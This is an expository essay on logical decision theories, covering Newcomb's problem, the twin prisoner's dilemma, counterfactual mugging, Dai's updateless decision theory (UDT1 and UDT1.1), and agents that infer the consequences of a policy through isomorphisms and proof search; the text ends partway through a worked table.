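# How logical decision theories infer the consequences of choosing a policy

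## Choosing when the world contains copies and predictors of the chooser

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain which outcome each option will bring. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means picking the option with the highest average value across possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that option. Nearly everyone accepts this loose statement of the rule. Philosophers disagree over what "given that option" means, and their interpretations can lead to different choices when the world contains something whose behaviour matches the agent's reasoning, such as an exact copy of the agent or a good predictor of it. Logical decision theories (LDTs) are a family of theories for such worlds. An agent following an LDT chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs,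 so it has to work out what depends on that output.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing").

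In evidential decision theory (EDT), the probability of an outcome "given the option" is an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome would be if one learned that the agent had taken the option. Because the predictor is nearly always right, learning that the agent had taken one box would be strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000. The expected payoff of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has a 1% chance of paying $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of paying $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

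In causal decision theory (CDT), the only dependence that counts is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "causal rather than merely evidential". The agent's choice can't affect whether the million is already in the box. Let p be the agent's probability that it is. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

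The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Two agents sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way and from the same considerations. The payoffs, with the agent's first in each pair, are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

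A follower of CDT again holds the other party's choice fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for any p, so twins who both reason this way defect, and each gets 1. A follower of EDT starts from the probability m that the two choices match. Cooperating is then worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better whenever m is above three quarters. With a perfect twin, m is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

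Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, which explains why the same dispute arises in both. In his version, each prisoner gets a thousand dollars if he defects. Whether or not he defects, he also gets a million if and only if his partner does not defect, so the partner takes the place of the predictor. Lewis pointed out that a prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it, and that the most obvious way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica of them, put it in a replica of their predicament and watch what it does.

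The replica doesn't have to be a good one, either. Lewis showed that CDT and EDT recommend different choices once the average estimated reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the sure gain divided by the value of the big prize. With a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the twin table, defecting always adds 1 and the twin's cooperation always adds 2, so r is one half and the threshold is three quarters, as before. Some critics dispute that the two problems are identical. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked asymmetries in what the choosers know. But the threshold at which CDT and EDT diverge is calculated the same way in both problems.

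Lewis favored defecting, and taking both boxes, however certain the match. He reasoned that a prisoner's choice doesn't affect whether he is betrayed, and that defecting leaves him a thousand dollars better off either way. When critics point out that one-boxers end up rich, causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems are rigged in this way. A predictor could pay only those agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that wouldn't make alphabetical choice rational. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds to the decision, regardless of how the agent reached it. This weakens the charge of unfairness but doesn't answer Lewis's own argument, which holds the contents of the box fixed while the choice varies. The main disagreement is over whether it is legitimate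 to imagine that.

### Why good news is not enough

EDT one-boxes and cooperates, but it goes wrong when correlations have a different origin, such as a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless and worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT refrains, because learning that she smoked would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes and loses nothing by it. Some versions of EDT do recommend smoking, for example by supposing that the agent has already learned what she can from her own craving, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

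Yudkowsky and Soares want to one-box and smoke, although the choice seems to be between a theory that one-boxes and refrains and one that two-boxes and smokes. To support the combination, they imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. One is to take a single box, and it takes effect before the predictor examines her. The other is to give up smoking, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first, because it causes the box to be full, and decline the second, because it does nothing for her health. So even by CDT's standards, the predictor and the lesion differ in a way that matters to choice, which is that only the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning.

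### Decisions as outputs, and policies

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program, which returns the same output for the same input on any machine that runs it correctly. Its decision is then a fact about the program, much as 7336 is a fact about 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may have different designs and exchange no signals, but if both work, both show 7336. Someone who sees one display can infer the other, and nobody would plan for the two answers to differ.

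An exact twin with exactly the same input runs the same computation as the chooser. A follower of CDT compares "I defect and she cooperates" with "we both cooperate", but the first would require one computation to have two different results. The only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. With an imperfect twin or a 99% predictor, the connection is weaker, but the same reasoning applies to the extent that the other party gets the computation right.

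Two copies of a program may act differently if they receive different inputs, such as a red light and a green one. But they share the same mapping from inputs to outputs, which is the agent's *policy*. A policy specifies an output for every input the agent might receive, including inputs that never arrive. With ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are 1,024 policies.

A policy's entries for inputs other than the current one can matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which an agent is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to town only if she is going to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying can no longer cause her rescue. Nor is it further evidence of the rescue, since she can see that it has happened.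 If she caught herself refusing, she would conclude that the driver had misjudged her. Followers of CDT and EDT would therefore both refuse to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves them to die in the desert. His offer depends on the agent's policy for the input "I am in town", which he consults while she is still receiving a different input.

Not everyone accepts that a rational agent should follow the profitable policy when the time comes to pay. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a related case, Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. It argues that the rational agent takes both boxes, because she is then guaranteed $1,000 more than if she took one. Almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but on this view the one-boxers' wealth does not show whether their choice was rational.

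### Not knowing one's own output

An agent that knows its own source code still has a decision to make, even though the code fixes its output, because it has not yet computed that output. Similarly, a person who can multiply and is shown two long numbers does not know their product until she works it out, even though she needs no more evidence about the world. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, but that one has not yet computed, is called *logical uncertainty*. Textbook probability theory does not allow for it, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what the reasoner is certain of.

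A deciding agent is logically uncertain about its own decision, and the calculation that would resolve this uncertainty is its own deliberation. In the twin problem, the agent does not know whether it will cooperate or whether its twin will, but it knows that the two answers are the same. An ordinary causal model has no natural place for this knowledge, because it contains events and their causes, and the result of a computation is neither. Timeless decision theory, an early LDT, adds nodes to the model for this purpose. As the LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory* describes it, these nodes represent abstract computations, such as a sum, and the agent's uncertainty about their results. The agent's own decision is one of these nodes.

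### The shared principle and its history

Logical decision theories share a rule that Yudkowsky words as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." In the twin case, an agent following this rule compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has worked out, more or less accurately, what the algorithm returns, so the prediction varies with the output and the agent takes one box. The lesion doesn't depend on the algorithm's output, so its probability is the same whatever the agent chooses, and the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two systems that compute the same function.

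This intuition is older than logical decision theories. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in a single round. They quote J. V. Howard's later version of the argument, which uses the same payoffs of 1 and 2 for matching choices. Row reasons that Column is very like him and in the same situation, so Column will make the same choice, just as two good students given the same sum will reach the same answer. Row should therefore cooperate. In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" and held that players need only know that they have similar mental ability.

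The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1987 that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and should be able to exploit their mistakes. This is a good objection to simply assuming that an opponent reasons as the player does, but it is weaker against an agent who can find out what the opponent computes. Much of the later work is an attempt to make this possible.

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) applied related ideas to Newcomb's problem, and LaVictoire and colleagues list it among the works that inspired their own. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) turned the symmetry argument into a formal procedure, using the extended causal models just described, and presented it as a formalisation of superrationality. Yudkowsky had earlier summarised the theory in a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, after Wei Dai asked why he had never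 mentioned that it was mainly about logical uncertainty. By then Dai had published his own proposal, which the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, before it was named updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an updateless agent as one that has the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything. Dai's first version, UDT1, picks an output for the input at hand. The later UDT1.1 picks the whole mapping first, after which the agent need only look up the entry for each input that arrives, as McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, is the most recent theory in this line. Its agent looks for the output of its own decision function that would yield the best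 outcome.

The theories can be set next to each other by writing down the probability that each attaches to an outcome o in the expected-utility sum. Yudkowsky gives them roughly as follows:

- EDT: P(o | a), the probability of o on learning that the agent took action a.
- CDT: P(a □→ o), the probability that o would come about if the agent were to do a, with everything a does not cause held fixed.
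- FDT: P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▹ o), the probability of o on the supposition that, as a matter of logic, the agent's algorithm Q outputs policy π.

The first expression is textbook probability, and the theory of causal models gives rules for computing the second. There is no agreed procedure for computing the third. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has specified an exact algorithm for the ▹ sign. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, says that the theory still lacks an account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something that it logically cannot return, and of when two algorithms are similar enough for the output of one to bear on the other.

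The standard examples hide the problem of how an agent learns what else changes when its policy changes, because they stipulate the answer. They say outright, for instance, that the other player is the agent's twin. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program has to work out the relationship itself. The program may be written in another language, with different names for the actions and the steps in a different order. A predictor may use a full simulation or only some notes. Lewis allowed for replicas in the form of beads on an abacus or marks on paper, which resemble the original "only by way of some complicated isomorphism", and someone has to discover the isomorphism before it can inform a choice.

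## What an agent must infer from its choice of policy

### Computational and logical consequences

An agent choosing between two outputs needs to know what difference the choice would make to the programs around it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced UDT, Dai sorts these differences into two classes. Let S be the agent's source code and X the input it has received, which contains all its memories and sensory data. If another program P calls S as a subroutine on X, P's later steps may depend on what S returns. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of the output. Anyone who can read P can find them by locating the call to S and following the run from there.

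The *logical consequences* of an output extend to programs that never call S. Suppose P′ calls a different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S for the same input. The output of S then has consequences for how P′ runs, even though searching P′ for calls to S would find nothing. Dai also mentions looser relationships, in which S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs. In the latter case, an agent that has received X needs to know whether the two programs agree on X.

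If both prisoners in the twin dilemma run S on the same input, the agent can infer from computational consequences alone that their choices match. If one runs S′ instead, the agent needs a theorem about the two programs, which it may not know.

Dai applies the same scheme to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S inside it. An agent that isn't sure which program describes its universe can consider a list of these world programs and have preferences about how all of them run. In the simplest case, how much the agent values events in one program doesn't depend on events in another, so its preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run.

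### UDT1 and the mathematical intuition

McAllister restates Dai's prose description of UDT1 as a formula. The agent has a list of world programs, and each program has a set of execution histories, which are complete records of what the program might do. E is a combination of histories, one for each program, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would produce the histories E if the agent returned output Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1 over all E.

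When UDT1 receives X, it computes the expected utility of every possible output Y:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

It then returns the output with the highest total.

Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition", and neither he nor McAllister explains how it works. Dai introduced it as a placeholder because how to handle logical uncertainty was an open problem. He considered even the use of expected utility under logical uncertainty provisional. McAllister adds that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the world programs' source code M has access to. M needs only enough information about the programs to assign probabilities to their histories.

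This gap matters because all the reasoning about copies, predictors and equivalent programs takes place inside M. Two UDT1 agents with the same preferences and the same input can make different choices if only one agent's M recognises S′ as equivalent to S.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging. A highly reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed heads. The agent has just learned that the coin landed heads.

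Dai writes the problem as a short program that takes the result of the toss and starts the agent's balance at $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S pays. On tails, it calls a prediction routine, which estimates what S would return on "heads", and it adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S pays. The agent values the average of the two final balances. With a perfect predictor, the results are these:

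| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updated on the news of heads would disregard the tails run and compare paying $0 with paying $100, so it would refuse. UDT1 has no separate updating step. It may ignore a program only if the program neither calls S on the current input nor depends logically on the output. Nobody asks the agent for anything in the tails run, but that run depends on what S returns on "heads", so UDT1 keeps it in the sum.

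Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Let *a* be the probability that it predicts payment if S pays, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000*a* dollars on average, and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*b*, so paying is better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.01. If *a* is 0.51 and *b* is 0.49, paying is worth $2,600 and refusing $2,550.

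If M finds no connection between S and the prediction routine, *a* equals *b* and the agent refuses, because refusing is then better by $50. Dai doesn't show the code of the prediction routine, which might run S itself, a rewritten version of S or a crude rule of thumb. The agent has to examine the routine to estimate how its result varies with S's output, and it chooses based on that estimate.

Ignoring irrelevant programs also reproduces ordinary learning from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the agent forecasts the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the first ball was red, the agent's next forecast doesn't affect the runs in which the first ball was white, because those runs never call S with this history. The second ball is red in four ninths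 of the possible orders that begin with red. A forecast of 4/9 for red therefore gives the best average score, and Bayes' rule gives the same figure.

### One program with two inputs

When Dai explained how UDT1 solves such problems, he often talked as if the agent found the best complete policy and then followed it. The formula, however, only tells the agent to find the best output for the input at hand. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best policy, but in 2010 he found an apparent counterexample.

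Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B. If they choose different options without communicating, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

The copy with the number 1 has to estimate what its choice implies about the other copy's output. If M implies that the outputs will be the same, A and B are both worth nothing, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If M implies that the outputs will differ, A and B are both worth $10 to each copy, so the agent is again indifferent and might as well choose A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so M was wrong that the outputs would differ, and both copies get nothing.

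Dai's remedy was UDT1.1, which chooses the whole mapping first. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a mapping *f* in place of a single input and output:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, f\*, and returns f\*(X). In Dai's game there are four mappings to compare:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
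| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings tie, but this is harmless because both copies break the tie in the same way. Neither has used its number yet, so they do the same calculation and apply the same rule, for example taking the mapping that comes first in a fixed order. Both select "A on 1, B on 2", then each looks up the entry for its own number, so they choose different options. However, the agent has to compare whole mappings, and the number of mappings grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

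UDT1 can also go wrong when there is no tie. LessWrong's article on UDT describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose M gives probability *r* that the simulated agent asks for $10, whatever the real one asks for. Asking for $10 is then worth 10*r* dollars, and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*). If *r* is more than two thirds, UDT1 asks for $10. The simulated agent has the same M, so it also asks for $10, as the real agent expected, and the real agent gets $10 when it could have had $20. UDT1.1 compares "$10 on either result", "$20 on either result" and the two mixed policies, and it chooses $20 on either result.

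### Whether a better intuition would rescue UDT1

McAllister disagreed that Dai's game required a new theory. In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that UDT1 places few restrictions on M, and he constructed an M with which UDT1 wins. With this M, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, so it chooses A. Copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, so it chooses B. Both are right, and they collect the money.

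Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that this was cheating, because McAllister had started from the answer he wanted and chosen an M to produce it. The same method could make an agent take any available action, including the worst one. Nesov thought of a mathematical intuition as a general algorithm that takes any world program and computes how plausible each history is, given the agent's output. Its designer can't fill in the answers for a particular game. If the algorithm has no way to infer what the other copy will do, it should leave that uncertain.

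McAllister then tried to show that reasonable conditions would select a winning M without assuming the answer. He required that M assign an outcome to each output with certainty, that the agent receive the utility it expects, and that M correctly predict what would happen if someone altered one copy's output and left the other's alone. He checked the possible cases for Dai's game and found that every M that met all three conditions was a winning one. For example, an M that predicts the copies' outputs will always match fails the last condition, because if both copies choose A and someone changes one output to B, the outputs differ.

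This answers part of Nesov's objection, but the conditions are too weak to serve as a general rule. In the game with $10 and $20, an M that assigns probability 1 to the simulated agent saying $10 meets all of them. The agent asks for $10 and gets it, and if someone changed its answer to $20 without changing the simulated agent's, it would get nothing, as M predicts. Using this M therefore costs the agent $10. McAllister doubted that his conditions would be enough for other games. Even in Dai's game, two different functions meet them, one for each winning mapping, so the designer needs another rule to choose between them.

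UDT1.1 avoids these difficulties in games among instances of one program with one set of preferences, the only conditions under which Dai described its solution as straightforward. He also gave a harder game for two agents that are alike except in their preferences. They must again choose different options, but one way of doing so gives the first agent 5 and the second 4, and the other way reverses these payoffs. Dai could find no principled way for the agents to settle on one of these outcomes. He suspected that reasoning about logical correlations would not always lead separate agents to a good and fair result, because it had not been enough even for copies of a single agent.

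### The same problem under different labels

Consider the twin dilemma again, but with a different program in each room. Row runs S. Column runs S′, which another programmer wrote independently. Row chooses between top and bottom and Column chooses between left and right, with Row's payoff first in each pair:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bottom | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's input contains this table and the words "you are Row". Column's input contains the same table and the words "you are Column". S tries to maximise Row's payoff, and S′ tries to maximise Column's.

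Let ρ be the relabelling that exchanges Row with Column, top with left, and bottom with right. Applying ρ to Row's input produces Column's input. For example, the outcome where Row plays bottom and Column plays left becomes the outcome where Column plays right and Row plays top, and the defector gets 3 in both. Two inputs are *isomorphic* if some one-to-one relabelling of players and actions turns the problem in one into the problem in the other, with every payoff going to the corresponding player at the corresponding outcome.

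An agent running UDT1.1 in Row's room can evaluate four mappings, because S has two possible outputs on Row's input and two on Column's. But the world program calls S only on Row's input and calls S′ in the other room, so S's output on Column's input has no computational consequences. If M traces only the calls to S, it assigns the same probability *p* to Column playing left under all four mappings. Bottom is then better by 1 whatever *p* is, just as it was for a follower of CDT. The agent therefore defects, even though it has compared complete policies as UDT1.1 requires.

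To cooperate, it needs the further premise that the two programs give corresponding outputs on corresponding inputs:

S′(ρ(x)) = ρ(S(x))

On this premise, if S returns top on Row's input, S′ returns left on Column's, and Row gets 2. If S returns bottom, S′ returns right and Row gets 1, so top is better. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses essentially the same equation to define isomorphic functions, which differ only by an invertible relabelling of their inputs and outputs.

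Row might only suspect that the premise is true. *Pragmatic FDT* proposes to weigh the two possibilities: with some probability the other process responds as the isomorphism requires, and otherwise it behaves as a causal analysis would predict. Let *q* be the probability that the premise holds, and suppose that otherwise Column plays left with probability *p* regardless of what Row does. The values are:

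- Top: 2*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2*p*
- Bottom: *q* + (1 − *q*)(2*p* + 1)

The difference is 2*q* − 1, so Row should cooperate if the premise is more likely true than false, whatever *p* is. This agrees with the earlier threshold of three quarters for the probability that the choices match. If *p* is one half, the programs' choices match by chance half the time even when the premise is false, so a *q* of one half gives an overall match probability of three quarters.

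The exchange of goals is part of the premise: S′ tries to maximise Column's payoff, as S does Row's. If both rooms instead ran S, with both instances trying to maximise Row's payoff, UDT1.1 would choose bottom on Row's input and left on Column's. This gives Row 3 and Column 0, which the instance in Column's room would willingly accept because its goal is Row's payoff.

None of this shows that a separately written program will meet the condition. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post describes two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play a prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. The commenter argues that if the designers would defect in such a game, they should build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. An agent that knew only that its opponent had a capable designer would have little evidence that *q*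 is high.

### Why choosing a policy is not enough

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reach the same conclusion about a twin with identical source code. Their graphs include variables for the agents' policies as well as their actions. They treat FDT as a form of CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a policy without first updating on its observations, and it uses a logical notion of causation, in which changing how its source code behaves changes how every instance of that code behaves.

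To separate the effects of the two changes, MacDermott and colleagues consider a theory that makes only the first, which they call updateless CDT. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent, because the predictor responds to the agent's policy. But it defects in the twin dilemma. They write that "policy-selection alone is not enough" for cooperation there, because on a physical understanding of causation the twin's policy isn't an effect of the agent's own. They add that being updateless can't change the result in a game where each player makes one unconditional choice, because there is no observation to disregard.

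In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) also describe UDT as a combination of two separate ideas, and they illustrate the difference with a blackmail problem. A researcher threatens to activate a computer virus that will cost an artificial agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent's behavior from its source code, and deploys the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is deployed, ordinary CDT recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. Updateless CDT recommends a policy of refusing to pay, which the researcher predicts and therefore never deploys the virus.

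In the version Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher obtained the agent's original source code before the agent could modify itself. The researcher predicts what an instance started from that code would do, including whether it would commit to refusing to pay. A causal reasoner treats this instance's choice as independent of its own. If the instance commits to refusing, the virus never comes and the agent's own commitment is unnecessary. If the instance doesn't commit, the virus comes anyway, and the agent would rather be free to pay. It therefore declines to commit, the researcher predicts this, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even updateless CDT pays here. An agent that recognises the predicted instance as another run of its own reasoning would commit to refusing and expect the researcher to predict that the instance does too.

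### When assuming equal outputs is the mistake

An agent that assumes anyone facing an isomorphic input will make the corresponding choice loses the prize in Dai's game with the two numbers. The inputs 1 and 2 are isomorphic because swapping the numbers while leaving A and B as they are preserves every payoff. The agent would therefore infer that its copy must give the same output and conclude that it cannot win, although the policy "A on 1, B on 2" wins every time.

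A program can treat two inputs differently even if they are isomorphic. S(1) and S(2) are separate entries in one policy, and UDT1.1 can choose both. Row can't choose the output of S′ separately from that of S if S′ really computes the relabelled version of S, because the two outputs then correspond under every policy that Row could choose. Before an agent evaluates its policies, it has to distinguish the relations between outputs that hold whatever it chooses from those that its choice determines.

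Even when two separately written programs correspond, the payoffs may not determine how. In Dai's game, a relabelling that exchanges the numbers preserves the payoffs whether or not it also exchanges A with B. If S′ treats input 2 exactly as S treats input 1, the two programs always give the same output and no deterministic policy can win. If S′ also exchanges A and B, they always give different outputs and any policy wins. In the twin dilemma, by contrast, only one outcome pays 2 to each player, so any relabelling that preserves the payoffs must match cooperation with cooperation.

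Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error, have studied a related problem called zero-shot coordination. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that programs trained separately, each by playing with itself, often learn policies that do not work together. Earlier researchers had assumed that the players could agree in advance on a learning algorithm but not on labels for their actions and observations. Under that assumption, the players in Dai's game could not rely on a convention such as "player 1 takes A", because they would have no shared labels with which to state it. Treutlein and colleagues observe that this "label-free" problem had previously been defined only informally.

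### The abilities an agent needs

To make these inferences for itself, an agent must find its own computation in its model of the world. Dai assumes that the agent can inspect a world program and find every call to S on the current input. This is easy in a short program with named functions. But a description of the physical world in terms of particles contains no function names, so the agent would have to recognise which processes amount to running S and which input each run receives.

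The boundary of the computation may also be unclear. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent distributed over several machines, and an experiment in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A model that treated the circuit as self-contained would have left out part of what determined its output.

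The agent must also recognise programs that compute the same function as its own. *Pragmatic FDT* gives the example of the sorting methods bubble sort and quicksort, which go through very different steps but return the same sorted list. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as the agent's. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

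No universal test can determine whether a program is equivalent to S. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T to the end, discards the result, and then does whatever S does. The new program is equivalent to S if T eventually stops, but it never returns anything if T runs forever. A universal test for equivalence to S would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

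Despite the theorem, an agent can often prove that two short programs are equivalent. If both programs are certain to stop and have only a few possible inputs, the agent can compare all their outputs. *Pragmatic FDT* lists other everyday methods, such as checking whether the code is identical or testing both programs on many inputs to look for a disagreement. Testing can disprove equivalence but can't establish it for untested inputs. An agent also can't always find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's program. If S and S′ each wait for the result of running the other, neither ever returns an output.

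Once the agent has found a related program, it must use the relabelling to translate its own choice into the other program's action. If each player has ten actions, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair one player's actions with the other's. The payoffs usually rule out most of these, but they sometimes leave more than one, as in Dai's game. The relabelling doesn't have to cover everything the two programs might do. *Pragmatic FDT* observes that a player facing an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect, even though their thoughts also correspond in every detail.

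Finally, the agent must evaluate policies it will not adopt. If S is deterministic, it implements only one policy, and every other value of *f* in M(f, E) describes something S does not do. The agent still needs sensible probabilities for these cases because it chooses by comparing policies. Suppose S plays top against its relabelled twin because it expects bottom to yield 1. If M gave 3 for bottom, S would play bottom instead, and so would its twin.

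There is still no agreed way to calculate these probabilities. *On Functional Decision Theory* questions whether the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A in this situation. This is an ordinary possibility, since some possible agents do choose A.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that an experimenter can estimate the effect of an ordinary action by assigning it at random to similar agents and recording the results. Nobody knows of a corresponding experiment to estimate what would happen if all existing instances of a program behaved differently. They conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent following FDT could find out what it needs to know.

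## Deriving consequences by proof

UDT leaves open how the mathematical intuition M works. The strictest option is to let the agent rely only on theorems. It reads its own source code and the world program, looks for proofs of statements of the form "if my algorithm returns *a*, the utility is *u*", and returns the *a* with the highest *u* among the proofs it finds.

Let A be the output of the agent's program and U the utility that the world program computes. The statement is then A = *a* → U = *u*. The arrow is the "if … then" of ordinary logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. In the examples below, each program receives a single input, so choosing an output is the same as choosing a policy. With several inputs, *a* would stand for a mapping from inputs to outputs.

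### Choosing by theorem

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, published an algorithm of this kind, building on Dai's UDT and on an idea of Nesov's:

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form A = *a* → U = *u*.
2. Among the theorems found, pick the one with the largest *u*.
3. Return the *a* in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the opaque box if and only if the agent's program returns "one box". Two theorems follow from the world program, without any analysis of the agent's code: one-boxing implies a utility of 1,000,000, and two-boxing implies 1,000. The agent takes one box because that implies the higher utility.

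The agent is deterministic and returns "one box", so "A = two boxes" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including that the utility is a billion. But if the agent's axioms prove only truths, it will never find a proof that two-boxing yields a billion. If it found one, a billion would be the largest utility on its list, so it would take both boxes. The world program would then return 1,000, and the axioms would have proved something false. The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument assumes that its axioms are consistent, which the agent can't prove.

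A reader asked what the algorithm adds to a much simpler one, which replaces every call to the agent with a constant, runs the world program and keeps the constant that gives the best result. Slepnev answered that it adds little, except when the world program calls a second program that provably returns the same value as the agent, which the simpler method would miss. Another participant added that a world program might contain two such programs and never call the agent's own code. If the agent can prove that both are equivalent to itself, its decision still determines the result. Dai called these effects logical consequences, and here the agent finds them without being told which parts of the world program depend on its decision.

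### The twin dilemma as a proof search

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a later version that uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to describe programs and proofs. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome *o*, it goes through the actions in turn and returns an action *a* as soon as it learns that PA proves A = *a* → U = *o*. If it finds no such theorem for any outcome, it returns the action that comes first in alphabetical order.

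Against a twin with identical code, the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search goes like this:

| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| If I cooperate, I get 3 | No: the twin also cooperates, which pays 2 |
| If I defect, I get 3 | No: the twin also defects, which pays 1 |
| If I cooperate, I get 2 | Yes, so the agent cooperates |

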